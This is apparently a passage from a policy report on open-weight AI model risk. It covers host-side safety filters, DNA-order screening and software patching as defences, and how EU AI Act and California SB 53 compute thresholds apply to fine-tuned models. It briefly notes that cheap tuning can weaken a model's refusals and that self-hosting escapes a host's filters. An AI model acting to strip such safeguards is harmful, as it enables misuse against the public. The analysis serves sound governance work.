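*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that the danger of deliberate misuse of frontier open models comes mainly from well-funded, skilled people, because the largest models are hard to run and tune. Most other users have to access them through a hosting provider.

Some safeguards that fail when people download a model work when a host runs it. For example, a host can use a filter to check every request and answer. Customers can't delete this filter, though they could if they ran the model themselves. Tuning the model doesn't weaken the filter either, because the filter is a separate program. Hosts that also offer tuning can run the same safety tests before and after a customer's training and show the customer what changed.

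Safety checks by hosts work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If hosts with 80% of the traffic check for dangerous mistakes by agents, they cover most accidents, because ordinary customers have no reason to avoid the check. But a fraudster will look for a host that doesn't check. Hosts' influence will also shrink as small models improve, because fewer people will need a host if a model that fits on a home computer can do what today's large models do.

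A deployer's limits on what a model can access also still apply after the model is tuned. An agent that answers customers' questions about deliveries doesn't need permission to issue refunds or delete records. Such limits keep working when the company changes models, so they are especially valuable to companies that often switch or retune.

### Defences that work whichever model is used

Some defences don't involve the AI model, so they still work when attackers can choose among several unprotected models. If the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw and 80% of users install the update, those users are safe from attacks on that flaw whichever model the attacker uses, including models released later. The other 20% remain exposed, so helping them update may prevent more harm than another round of model testing.

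In biology, an attacker who gets instructions from an AI model may still need to order DNA. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the instructions came from a frontier model, a small tuned one or a textbook. But an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, so screening is much more effective if every company does it.

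BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by a British research institute, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had safeguards. Of the most capable tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were fully open. Screening DNA orders looks more practical than adding safeguards to hundreds of tools that people can already download.

IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes that the international report also calls for stronger critical infrastructure and better tools to detect AI-generated content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tools for tracing harmful models to their origins, because prevention alone isn't reliable once weights are public. These projects often need outside money because a company that tunes a model for its own use has little reason to pay for another company's software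 updates or a laboratory's screening system.

### Which derived models the law covers

The main AI laws in Europe and California use training compute to decide which developers have special duties. A common estimate of the number of calculations in training is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Take the earlier example of tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens, and suppose its developer originally trained it on 15 trillion.

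| Training run or legal threshold | Number of calculations |
|---|---|
| Tuning the model | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Original training of the model | 7 × 10²³ |
| EU threshold for presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's threshold for a frontier model | 10²⁶ |

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. According to BISI, the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

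A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. In the example, the company would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that threshold. This would cost about $2.2 million at Tinker's price, whereas the actual project cost $66.

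Nearly all tuned models therefore fall outside the one-third guideline, including LoRA adapters for making deepfakes. A company like Cursor, which retrained a huge model on a large body of data, is more likely to be covered. But compute is a poor guide to how much tuning changes a model's safety. A few dollars of training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the person who does it has no provider duties under the guideline.

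California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts later tuning towards the compute total, but a typical tuning project adds almost nothing.

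Even some of the strongest open models may be below California's threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so by the formula its training would exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. Moonshot probably used far fewer than 160 trillion tokens, although reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula may not capture.

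Other rules in the AI Act depend on what a system does rather than how much compute went into it. The Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, for example. An employer that uses a small tuned model for this can have legal duties even if the person who tuned it has none as a model provider.
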